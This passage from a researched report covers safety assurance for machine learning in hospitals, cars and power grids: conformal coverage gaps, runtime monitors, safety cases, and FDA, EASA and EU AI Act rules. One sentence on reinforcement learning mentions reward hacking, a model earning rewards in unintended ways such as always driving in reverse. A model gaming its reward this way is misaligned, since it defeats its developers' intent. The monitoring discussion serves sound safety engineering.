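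*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps in forecasts of Alzheimer's markers up to four years ahead. It tested two standard methods, one with a single margin of error for everybody and one with a separate margin for each subgroup. At least one method fell short of the coverage target for the highest-risk subgroup in 57 of 68 combinations of dataset, patient attribute, model and coverage target.

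The methods failed for different reasons. With a target of 90%, the single margin covered 82.5% of visits by patients with the most severe dementia. The model makes larger errors for these patients, so a margin based on all patients is too narrow for them, and collecting more data would not fix that. Separate margins leave small groups with too few calibration cases. With a target of 95%, they covered only 58% of visits by people with two copies of a high-risk gene variant.

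Combining several corrections raised coverage to 90% for the patients with severe dementia, but made their margins about twice as wide. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proposes a way to narrow such coverage gaps without naming the subgroups in advance. Zhong and colleagues note, however, that no method can guarantee the target coverage for every kind of patient without further assumptions about the data.

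#### Coverage after the data change

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) tested conformal prediction when the assumption of exchangeability fails badly. Five models were trained to detect chronic kidney disease using records from a hospital in India. Their conformal sets contained the right answer for 80% to 98% of other patients from the same hospital, but for only 21% to 25% of the 97 patients in Boston, against a target of 90%.

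This test was deliberately harsh. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston records, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. But the outputs often showed no sign of trouble. Logistic regression gave each Boston patient a single diagnosis and was right for 23 of them, the same number it would have got right by diagnosing kidney disease in everyone.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found a similar problem in business data from the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage was between 84% and almost 100% in validation but ranged from 12% to 100% afterwards. A method that keeps adjusting the margins restored average coverage but made the sets much less informative.

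### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a model's inputs or outputs during operation and can trigger a fallback. Some monitors look for inputs unlike the training data. For example, a monitor could measure how far the network's activations for a scan are from those for the most similar training scans, and raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

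Engineers can set the threshold the same way as a conformal margin. If they measure the distance for each of 99 familiar scans and use the 95th smallest as the threshold, at most 5% of further familiar scans should cause a false alarm. They have no such guarantee for misses, because the miss rate depends on unfamiliar scans that they don't yet have.

Eniolade's results show how high the miss rate can be. A conformal set is empty if no diagnosis is probable enough, and a hospital could treat an empty set as an alarm. Eniolade did not evaluate the sets as alarms, but the published set sizes are enough to calculate how the alarm would have performed.

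| Model | False alarms among 61 familiar patients | Misses among 97 Boston patients |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 2 (3%) | 46 (47%) |
| Random forest | 2 (3%) | 78 (80%) |
| Support vector machine | 5 (8%) | 91 (94%) |
| Naive Bayes | 0 (0%) | 96 (99%) |
| Logistic regression | 0 (0%) | 97 (100%) |

A program that counted missing inputs would have flagged all 97 Boston patients. Purpose-built detectors may do much better than empty sets, but a hospital would need to measure their miss rates on data from elsewhere before relying on them.

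False alarms matter too, especially in vehicles. If a monitor checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Braking each time would be dangerous. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car responds, but this delays its response to a real problem.

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs also can't detect a shortcut the model learned from familiar ones. The metal markers on chest X-rays were common in the training data, so a monitor would not have flagged a scan for containing one. Heat maps helped researchers suspect the markers, which is a good reason to keep using explanations to decide what to check. This is compatible with the view of Afroogh and colleagues, who want developers to keep analysing models' internal workings.

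Other monitors measure the conditions around the system. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents one for a self-parking car. The paper traces the danger of hitting a pedestrian to measurable causes such as fog, poor light and speed. During operation, the monitor combines measurements of these causes with estimates of the detector's reliability to produce a confidence score.

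They also used simulations to learn the limits of the car's safe operating conditions. Some of the resulting rules look strange. In heavy rain at higher speeds, one rule classifies the car as within its safe conditions when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres, and a companion rule classifies it as outside them when visibility is better. This may be an accident of the simulated data. The rules are at least readable, so a reviewer can question them.

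### A simple controller in reserve

An alarm is useful only if the system can respond by doing something safer. In the simplex arrangement, a complex controller such as a neural network normally runs the system, and a simple controller that engineers can verify takes over when necessary. The switch must happen while the simple controller can still prevent harm.

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres a second and can slow down by 5 metres a second every second. It needs v²/2a = 10 metres to stop, plus 3 metres if the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. If the simple controller brakes whenever a stationary obstacle is 13 metres away, engineers can prove that the car will stop in time, whatever the network outputs.

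The proof assumes that the car has detected the obstacle. In Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's parking system, the emergency brake acts when a neural-network object detector finds something too close. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner and the brake both fail. A separate laser sensor connected to the brake would make it less likely that both fail together.

The fallback also has to be safe in the situation at hand. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian while carrying out its planned response to a side impact. In medicine, no simple verified program can take over a difficult diagnosis, so the fallback is usually a clinician working without the model.

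### Simulating a grid action first

Grid operators can often test a proposed action before taking it. Suppose a power station at A supplies 150 megawatts to a town at C, partly through a direct line and partly through B. The route through B has twice the impedance, so it carries 50 megawatts and the direct line carries 100. The line from B to C has a limit of 45 megawatts, so a neural network proposes disconnecting the line from A to B to relieve it.

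A power-flow simulation shows that the direct line would then carry all 150 megawatts. If its limit is 140, the software rejects the proposal, and a conventional optimizer or an operator looks for another solution. If the limit is 160, the software still has to repeat the simulation for each contingency, because the town would have only one route for its power. The operator doesn't need to know why the network chose that line. But rejecting the proposal leaves the original overload, so the fallback has to fix it before the overloaded line overheats.

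The check takes time. Giraud and colleagues also built networks that propose generator settings and then use a conventional solver to calculate the resulting state of the grid. This combination was 40 to 140 times as fast as conventional optimization, whereas the networks that predicted voltages directly were 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast.

The solver ensured that power balanced at every point, but some lines on the 300-point grid still exceeded their limits in tests, so the software would have to check those limits too. Adding the solver also made it impossible to prove limits on line flows in advance, because the verifier could not propagate bounds through the solver's repeated corrections. A grid company that wants both kinds of assurance would currently have to use the voltage-predicting network and simulate its proposals separately, which would lose much of the speed.

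## How explanations and other evidence enter a safety case

A power-flow simulation can show that one switching action is safe, and a proof can show that a network stays within its limits on one model of the grid. Engineers must still decide from such results whether the whole system is safe enough to use, and they set out their reasoning in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is information such as a test result, and an argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim.

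### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a town plans to run a driverless shuttle that brakes when either a neural network or a laser sensor detects a pedestrian. The top claim in the shuttle's safety case is that both will miss the same pedestrian in no more than one in 100,000 encounters. The context for that claim is one mapped route, in daylight, at up to 30 kilometres an hour. If the town wants to run the shuttle at night, the engineers will need new evidence.

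| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt left open |
|---|---|---|
| The training images represent the people on the route | Counts of images by age, clothing, wheelchair use and weather | Nobody may have thought to count people carrying large objects |
| The network misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 | No misses in 30,000 test encounters | The encounters may be too similar, and retraining would make the result out of date |
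| The network responds to people, not to the crossing they stand on | Some heat maps highlighted the crossing's stripes, but erasing the stripes did not change the detections | The network may use a shortcut that no heat map revealed |
| The laser misses at most one pedestrian in 100 | Trials on the route | The laser and the network may fail in the same conditions |

Multiplying the two miss rates gives a combined rate of one in a million, well within the limit, but this calculation is valid only if the two sensors fail independently. Suppose both fail only in heavy rain, which accounts for 1% of encounters. In that rain, the laser misses everyone and the network misses one person in 100. The separate miss rates are still one in 100 and one in 10,000, so all the evidence is correct, but the top claim is false because the shuttle now misses one pedestrian in 10,000, ten times the limit.

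The heat maps are relevant to only one sub-claim, and they were useful there mainly because they led to the test with erased stripes, which is stronger evidence.

The safety case for a conventional system stays largely valid until the next design change. Lee and colleagues point out that this is no longer true when a system depends on a large model that another company maintains, because that company may update the model without notice. Developers may also have no certified system to compare the model with, so they have to argue that it is no worse than the people or software that did the job before. That argument is weaker if nobody established how safe those were.

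### The six stages of AMLAS

In 2021 researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety case alongside the model. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe its six stages, which would apply to the shuttle as follows:

1. **Scoping:** engineers describe the shuttle and its route, and decide which safety requirements the detector has to meet.
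2. **Safety requirements:** they translate these into terms that developers can test, such as acceptable rates of missed pedestrians and false alarms.
3. **Data management:** they specify data that are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and justify the specification. For example, the training images should come from the same model of camera as the shuttle's.
4. **Model learning:** developers train several candidate networks, test them and record their design choices.
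5. **Verification:** engineers check the chosen network against the requirements, using tests and, where possible, formal methods.
6. **Deployment:** they test the network inside the shuttle in realistic scenarios and keep a log of its errors.

Each stage produces an argument and evidence for the safety case. If the network fails a requirement, the engineers go back to an earlier stage.

Imrie and colleagues adapted the method for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error. Such a model has no fixed set of labelled examples, so the third stage instead produces plans for training, internal testing and verification. If the model trains in a simulator, the simulator has to meet the same standards as data would. Engineers also have to judge whole sequences of actions, since a model can earn rewards in a way nobody intended, such as always driving in reverse.

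This approach was tested on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal before its energy ran out in at least 60% of missions. It could spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. A separate team wrote the verification plan and kept it from the developers.

| | Developers' tests (1,000) | Verification, random starts (500) | Verification, starts near the obstacle (250) |
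|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and that the developers should return to the third stage. The evidence for the first failure is weak, because the measured rate of 57.6% comes from 250 trials and has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The developers' earlier figure of 60.2%, with a margin of three points, also did not show that the true rate was at least 60%. The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applied to every mission, but the tests measured an average, so many missions could have exceeded the limit even when the average was 15.5.

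The verification team also used a model checker, a program that calculates probabilities from a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour. The paper's printed formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so read literally they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest this is only a misprint, but if the software had contained the same mistake, the model checker would have verified the wrong property even if its calculations were correct.

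### Standards for road vehicles

Carmakers use separate standards for different sources of danger. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a memory chip corrupting the camera's image. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when the system is working as designed, such as the camera and neural network missing a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers have to look for triggering conditions like the low sun, including ones nobody has encountered yet.

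ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, it treats explainability as a safety-related property and requires engineers to analyse how errors arise and spread. In its model, a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness in the AI component, causing an error that can spread through the rest of the system. For example, a network that wasn't trained on images taken in low sun misses a pedestrian in those conditions, and the car doesn't brake.

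### Which explanations suit which stage

Priyadershi and colleagues examined whether common explanation methods can supply the evidence these documents call for. From the three standards and AMLAS, they derived 19 criteria and divided them among seven stages: hazard identification, safety requirements, data management, model development, verification, runtime monitoring and incident investigation. They gave a method 2 points if its type of output could meet a criterion, 1 if it could partly meet it and 0 if it could not. The last column shows the total points.

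| Method | Meets | Partly meets | Fails | Points out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Written reasons from a driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

SHAP scores badly because it ranks factors, whereas hazard analysis requires a causal chain. For a missed pedestrian, SHAP might rank low sun first and speed second. Hazard analysis needs a sequence in which the low sun causes the missed detection, which then causes the failure to brake. A more precise ranking would still not show what causes what.

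For each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues took the higher score of the two causal methods, subtracted the highest score of the four non-causal methods, and divided the result by the maximum possible score. In hazard identification, the structural causal model scored 8 out of 8 and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanations, scored 3, a gap of 62.5%. The gap was 50% in data management and incident investigation. They concluded that these three stages need causal methods because each gap exceeded their threshold of 30%. In the other four stages, non-causal methods did at least as well as causal ones. The structural causal model and the written reasons tied at 4 out of 6 for runtime monitoring, and SHAP was acceptable for setting requirements and for verification.

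They then ran three of the methods on the 1,996 driving clips from their test of causal graphs. SHAP produced a list, the causal model produced a graph, and the driving model produced sentences. These forms of output were nearly certain in advance, and they describe the result as a sanity check. The contents were more informative. The causal graph missed four of the seven disturbances. In the quarter of disturbed clips where the path changed most, the driving model's written reasons changed only 48.4% of the time. Among the cases they examined with SHAP where the path had moved but the written reasons had not changed, SHAP ranked the disturbance responsible among its top five inputs 52.9% of the time.

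A causal graph with the wrong arrows would still get full marks for output type, so a high score means only that a method could supply the right evidence. Priyadershi and colleagues accept that a non-causal method can be more useful in practice when the causal model is poor, as long as engineers use its results to find candidate causes rather than as the main evidence.

Their direct comparison of clean and disturbed clips did reveal all seven effects. They class it as correlational, but it is an intervention in Pearl's sense because they added the disturbances themselves. It is good evidence that a disturbance changes the path, although it does not show the steps in between.

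The scores also depend on how one reads the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues took "cause" in Pearl's strict sense, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. Their three conclusions still hold if any single score is lowered by one step, but a looser reading would change several scores at once. They also scored the methods themselves and tested only one driving model, which their own company made. They plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring.

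### Explainability in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls explainability a key property that any safety-related AI system should have. Its March 2024 concept paper defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results, with the right level of detail and at the right time. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need to know in detail how the model works internally. Pilots and air traffic controllers need a shorter explanation that helps them understand and anticipate its actions.

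EASA wants a safety case to include "learning assurance" as well as explanations. Learning assurance is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works on new data. Even so, the 2024 paper does not initially allow aircraft equipment at the two most critical levels to use models trained on labelled data, citing a lack of operating experience and of accepted ways to meet some of its objectives.

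EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation regulators in September that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also suggested that an AI tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, as grid operators can sometimes do with a conventional solver.

EASA's detailed rules are still proposals. EASA published the first, on AI that assists or cooperates with people, in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. It had not responded to the comments by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems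 in Aviation*, notes that developers have objectives to meet but no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

### SAFEXPLAIN's cars, trains and satellites

Railways have been even more cautious. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the train maker Alstom, reports that, because of strict standards and regulations, the industry uses AI only where safety does not depend on it. The EU-funded SAFEXPLAIN project, which ran from 2022 to 2025, tried to make AI acceptable in safety-critical trains, cars and satellites. insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes the project's demonstration of a design in which AI influences a decision but does not make it alone.

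The project added checks on whether to trust each prediction. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* gives the examples of a dog appearing in front of a system trained to identify only people, and of objects that overlap too much for the system to tell them apart. These checks can give reasons to doubt a prediction, but they don't explain why the model made it. In a safety case, they would support the claim that the system detects when its model is unreliable.

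The car demonstration ran in a driving simulator. According to SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025), one component detects lanes and objects, another uses written rules to decide when to brake, and a third checks the detections for anomalies. A reviewer can therefore read the braking rules even if the detector is opaque.

In a satellite demonstration by the company AIKO, a network estimated the position and orientation of another spacecraft during a simulated approach. The team added sensor noise, delayed images and altered the model, and AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* reports that the diagnostics detected every anomaly. It does not give the number of anomalies or the false-alarm rate. Because the team chose the anomalies, the result also provides little evidence that the diagnostics would detect unexpected ones.

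The rail work was meant to help detect anomalies in signalling or on-board equipment. SAFEXPLAIN's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* explains that Ikerlan, the partner responsible, simulated the algorithms' inputs and outputs to avoid buying expensive devices. Simulation is sensible during development, but the safety case for a real train would also need evidence that the simulation matches the devices it replaced.

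### When passengers can give instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model creates a further problem for a safety case if passengers can tell the car it drives what to do. An instruction to reverse may be safe in an empty car park but deadly when a child is behind the car. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two reusable patterns for this problem, one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones.

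They applied the patterns to SimLingo, a camera-based driving system that runs in a simulator. They listed nine situations, such as overtaking, changing lanes and reversing, and worked out what could happen if SimLingo followed a dangerous instruction in each. Ordinary hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so they added the expected results of safe instructions. The safety case divides the claim that SimLingo is safe enough into claims about each situation.

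SimLingo also comments on its driving in words. Yu and colleagues list this among its functions but leave arguments about explainability to future work. A safety case that relied on the commentary would need the further claim that the words match what determined the car's path, and tests of other driving models have shown that such a claim is hard to support.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation?

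After the hazard analysis, Yu and colleagues' procedure starts with the goal of showing that the system is safe, breaks it into smaller goals and searches the system's documents for evidence to support each one. They expect unsupported goals to reveal safety problems. But no step after the hazard analysis searches for evidence against a goal.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe, as in any safety case, tend to find evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

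Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork and missed the design flaws that led to the fire.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and focus them on the main risks. Defenders add that inspectors who check a system against a list of rules can be just as complacent, and that a written argument at least gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. Some engineers now include challenges in the safety case itself by listing defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the shuttle, one defeater would be that heavy rain disables both sensors. The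 engineers would then have to test the shuttle in heavy rain, exclude such weather from the context or record the doubt as unresolved.

Independent testing is another defence. The delivery vehicle's developers thought it met its requirements, and its trouble near the obstacle was discovered only because another team had planned tests that the developers could not see. Independent testing works less well if the two teams share assumptions, as they might if both had trained on the same simulator.

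Explanations can easily reinforce confirmation bias. An engineer who already believes the shuttle's detector is sound will take a heat map centred on a pedestrian as further proof, even though a detector that relies on a shortcut could produce the same map. A map that highlights the crossing's stripes is more useful, because it gives the engineer a specific defeater to test.

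## What regulators require

Engineers often write a safety case to satisfy a regulator, but regulators do not all want the same evidence. For a system that alerts hospital staff when a patient is deteriorating, a regulator could require an explanation of each alert, such as which readings triggered it. The regulator could instead ask for information about the system, such as where its training data came from, or for evidence of its performance, such as how many deteriorating patients it misses. Rules for medicine, vehicles and power grids mostly rely on these last two kinds of evidence. The best-known legal right to an explanation, in the European Union's AI Act, does not cover power grids, self-driving cars or most diagnostic software.

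### Software that American doctors can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, which usually means that the manufacturer has to submit evidence before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. In guidance reissued on 29 January, the FDA (2026) sets out four conditions for the exemption:

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
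- It works from medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition comes close to requiring an explanation, but it only helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software as a device. A company with an opaque model can still apply to sell it as a device. Even a perfect explanation would not exempt a model that reads chest X-rays from device regulation, because the model analyses images.

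To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the software's inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The description should cover the data and the results of clinical studies, so that doctors can judge whether the software suits their patients. The output should also show which readings are missing or unexpected. A doctor could have all this information and still be unable to follow the model's calculation.

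In one of the FDA's examples, software recommends what to do after a mammogram, based on the written report and the patient's record. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, and the decision is not urgent. The FDA would still regulate it as a device because doctors can't tell which information it takes from the record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

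A developer might try to use SHAP to supply those variables. But the FDA's recommendations do not include testing whether the model used the listed variables, so a plausible but unfaithful list might be enough. That gives companies a reason to add persuasive explanations, which seldom help people reject wrong advice. The FDA does note that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation in practice.

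#### When there is no time for a review

The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, even if it explains its output well. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid device regulation, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

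The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has not defined when a decision is urgent. Covington also finds that the FDA's guidance does not directly address how AI products could meet the conditions, although the agency presented the guidance as focused on AI.

Another law firm questions the evidence behind the rule. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, a tendency towards over-reliance that it expects to be worse under time pressure. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the FDA supports this with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The criticism of the citation is fair, but newer evidence, such as the 2023 test of biased models on chest X-rays, supports the general concern. That experiment did not compare urgent decisions with unhurried ones, so it doesn't show whether time pressure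 makes automation bias worse.

### Assessing generative devices somewhat like clinicians

A medical chatbot can receive almost any question and may answer the same question differently each time, so developers cannot test every case. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such products, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper explores an approach that the FDA describes as loosely inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated, but it does not change policy.

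The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department carries a lot, even though the software only provides information in both cases. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not make it count as less directive.

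Developers would first run the finished product through benchmarks covering up to ten areas. These include recognizing emergencies, admitting uncertainty, adjusting doses for weight and kidney function, and giving consistent answers when someone rewords a question. They would then test it under more realistic conditions, for example by running it on past patients' data, using it in a hospital with its answers hidden from staff, or having actors play patients. Riskier products might need a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

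Almost all of this is evidence of performance. None of the ten areas, as Innolitics lists them, tests whether the reasons a chatbot gives are the ones that produced its answer. The approach fits Alex London's argument for relying on validated results. But an exam may reveal less about a model than about a doctor. A doctor who can work out one child's dose can probably work out another's, while a model may do well because the test questions were in its training data. The FDA lists such contamination among the problems with public benchmarks.

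Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the two steps amount to verification and validation under new names. Lenz also finds a more basic gap, which is that developers are supposed to derive pass marks from written requirements, but the paper does not discuss how to write requirements for a product with such varied outputs, a problem that also arises with pedestrian detectors.

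#### Monitoring after the product is on sale

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly favours this trade, though it sells regulatory services to device makers and has lobbied for the idea since 2024. It argues that a study before launch measures only one version of a model, while monitoring continues as the model changes. The 3/n rule supports part of this argument, because ruling out a dangerous error that affects one patient in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases, and few companies could afford a study that large before launch.

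Monitoring finds an error only after it has reached a patient, and may not find it even then. A clinician reading a sample of conversations could spot a wrong dose but not an undiagnosed tumour. Lenz notes that the FDA has previously suggested relying on later data but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

Many of these products use language models supplied by outside companies, so monitoring would also have to detect when those companies update their models. The FDA suggests that these companies could voluntarily give it confidential information about a model's design, training data and known failures in healthcare, and commit to announcing updates. Regulators would then know more about the system, but doctors and patients would not see this information.

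### Reliable systems and less careful users in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom accepted 44 recommendations on healthcare AI in October 2026. Its AI Airlock programme, in which the medicines regulator works with companies to test AI medical devices under supervision, has found that users scrutinise a system less when it is reliable.

That finding is a problem for any rule that relies on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases and doctors catch 60% of its errors, so 2% of patients get a wrong result. An improved version is wrong in only 1% of cases, but the doctors have become less vigilant and catch just 10% of its errors, so 0.9% of patients get a wrong result. The new version is safer overall, but the doctors' review contributes almost nothing to its safety. A company that measured the 60% catch rate with the old version and assumed it would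 stay the same would have predicted wrong results for only 0.4% of patients.

A regulator could address this by asking for the error rate of doctors using the model, measured after months of use. An explanation feature would not replace that measurement.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes its main safety duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Some qualify because Annex III lists their use, as it does for safety components in electricity supply. Others qualify because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

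The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must give the organisation using the system instructions that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and any foreseeable risks to health or safety. The instructions have to describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so a provider whose model has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe. The provider would still have to show that users can interpret the output.

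Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may help a little, as warnings did in the experiment with images of coloured cells, but a doctor who knows about the bias can still accept a wrong diagnosis.

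#### The new dates

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to systems for the uses listed in Annex III. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027, and to systems in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

If a company puts a model on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once somebody significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged model for years without the protections of Articles 13 and 14. A model that is updated often would be more likely to lose the exemption.

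The duties for medical devices may also be reduced. The regulation requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product laws already give equal protection, so that it can limit the matching parts of the AI Act. The Commission could limit Articles 13 and 14, among others.

#### Who has a right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them if an organisation based it on the output of a high-risk system and they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2. That point includes critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic management.

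The table applies the Act to several systems. It assumes that each one is new on the market when the duties begin.

| System | Treatment under the AI Act | Main duties apply from | Right to an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that diagnoses disease from scans | Usually high-risk, as part of a medical device | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Software that ranks emergency patients without assessing or diagnosing them | High-risk use | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
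| Software that allocates home-care hours | High-risk use | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Safety component of a power grid | High-risk use, but critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Driving system of a car | Mostly left to vehicle law | Depends on vehicle law | No |

The medical examples that qualify come from the European Commission's *Essential Services*, which also includes software that checks eligibility for healthcare. They concern who gets care and how soon, not diagnosis. If a scan-reading model missed a patient's cancer, the patient would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

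Even people who have the right may learn little about the model. They can ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Suppose a local authority cuts an elderly man's home care. It could tell him that software proposed the new number of hours, that an official approved it, and that his record showed better mobility. He could then challenge a mistake in the record. But the software might have given his postcode more weight than his mobility, and the article does not expressly require the authority to check for this.

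According to AlgoSoc, the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not already provide one. The GDPR's right mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so Article 86 is likely to matter most when an official or a nurse makes the final decision with a model's help.

Probably nobody can use the right in Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The article formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, because the 2026 regulation did not postpone the chapter that contains it. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply to Annex III until December 2027, and systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes after that date.

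### Automated vehicles

Under Regulation 2026/1744, only these parts of the AI Act apply to high-risk systems in vehicles and certain other products: the classification rule, a new provision on real-world testing and some articles that mostly amend other laws. The European Union intends to add requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 to the laws for each type of product "in due course". Carmakers can therefore expect duties similar to the Act's duties on transparency and human oversight, but the plan does not include Article 86.

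A United Nations working party approved draft rules for automated driving systems in January 2026. The draft relies on a safety case, tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and reports on the system once it is on the road. It does not centre on explaining individual manoeuvres to passengers. This approach suits a car that has to brake within a fraction of a second, and manufacturers could still use explanations where they help, for example to support a claim that a detector responds to pedestrians rather than road markings.

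The United States has traditionally let manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of approving each model in advance. Regulators therefore don't rely on an explanation or a safety case before a car goes on sale. They can investigate defects and seek a recall, and they require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. This approach depends heavily on companies reporting honestly after the car is on sale, which Cruise at first failed to do.

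### Power grids

Grid software can be high-risk under the AI Act only if it is a safety component. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the test in the Commission's draft guidelines as a narrow gateway. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a model that detects anomalies in grid data, which is high-risk if it supports decisions about stability, load distribution or shutdowns, but not if it detects anomalies for a human operator to check, because it then only adds to the operator's information.

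The difference is hard to see, since an operator who checks an anomaly may well go on to decide about stability. Much depends on the provider's stated purpose, so companies have a reason to describe their products as aids to the operator. But the law also counts a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people, so the description alone should not determine whether a product is one.

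Demand forecasts fall outside the high-risk category, as do forecasts of imbalances between supply and demand over 15-minute intervals. The Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, but considers the link to any harm too indirect. Yet these forecasts are among the grid outputs that operators find hardest to check in advance.

In North America, NERC's mandatory reliability standards apply to grid companies whatever software they use. In a 2024 white paper, NERC advised that operators be able to question an AI system's results, but this advice is not binding, and NERC had no AI-specific reliability standard at the time. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, introduced SAFERai.power in August 2026, but an industry initiative cannot impose legal duties either.

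New York has taken a more direct approach by auditing how utilities use AI. Such an audit can identify which models a utility relies on and who checks their outputs. It does not by itself set a maximum error rate for the models or require a utility to explain to customers why a model's output contributed to cutting off their power.
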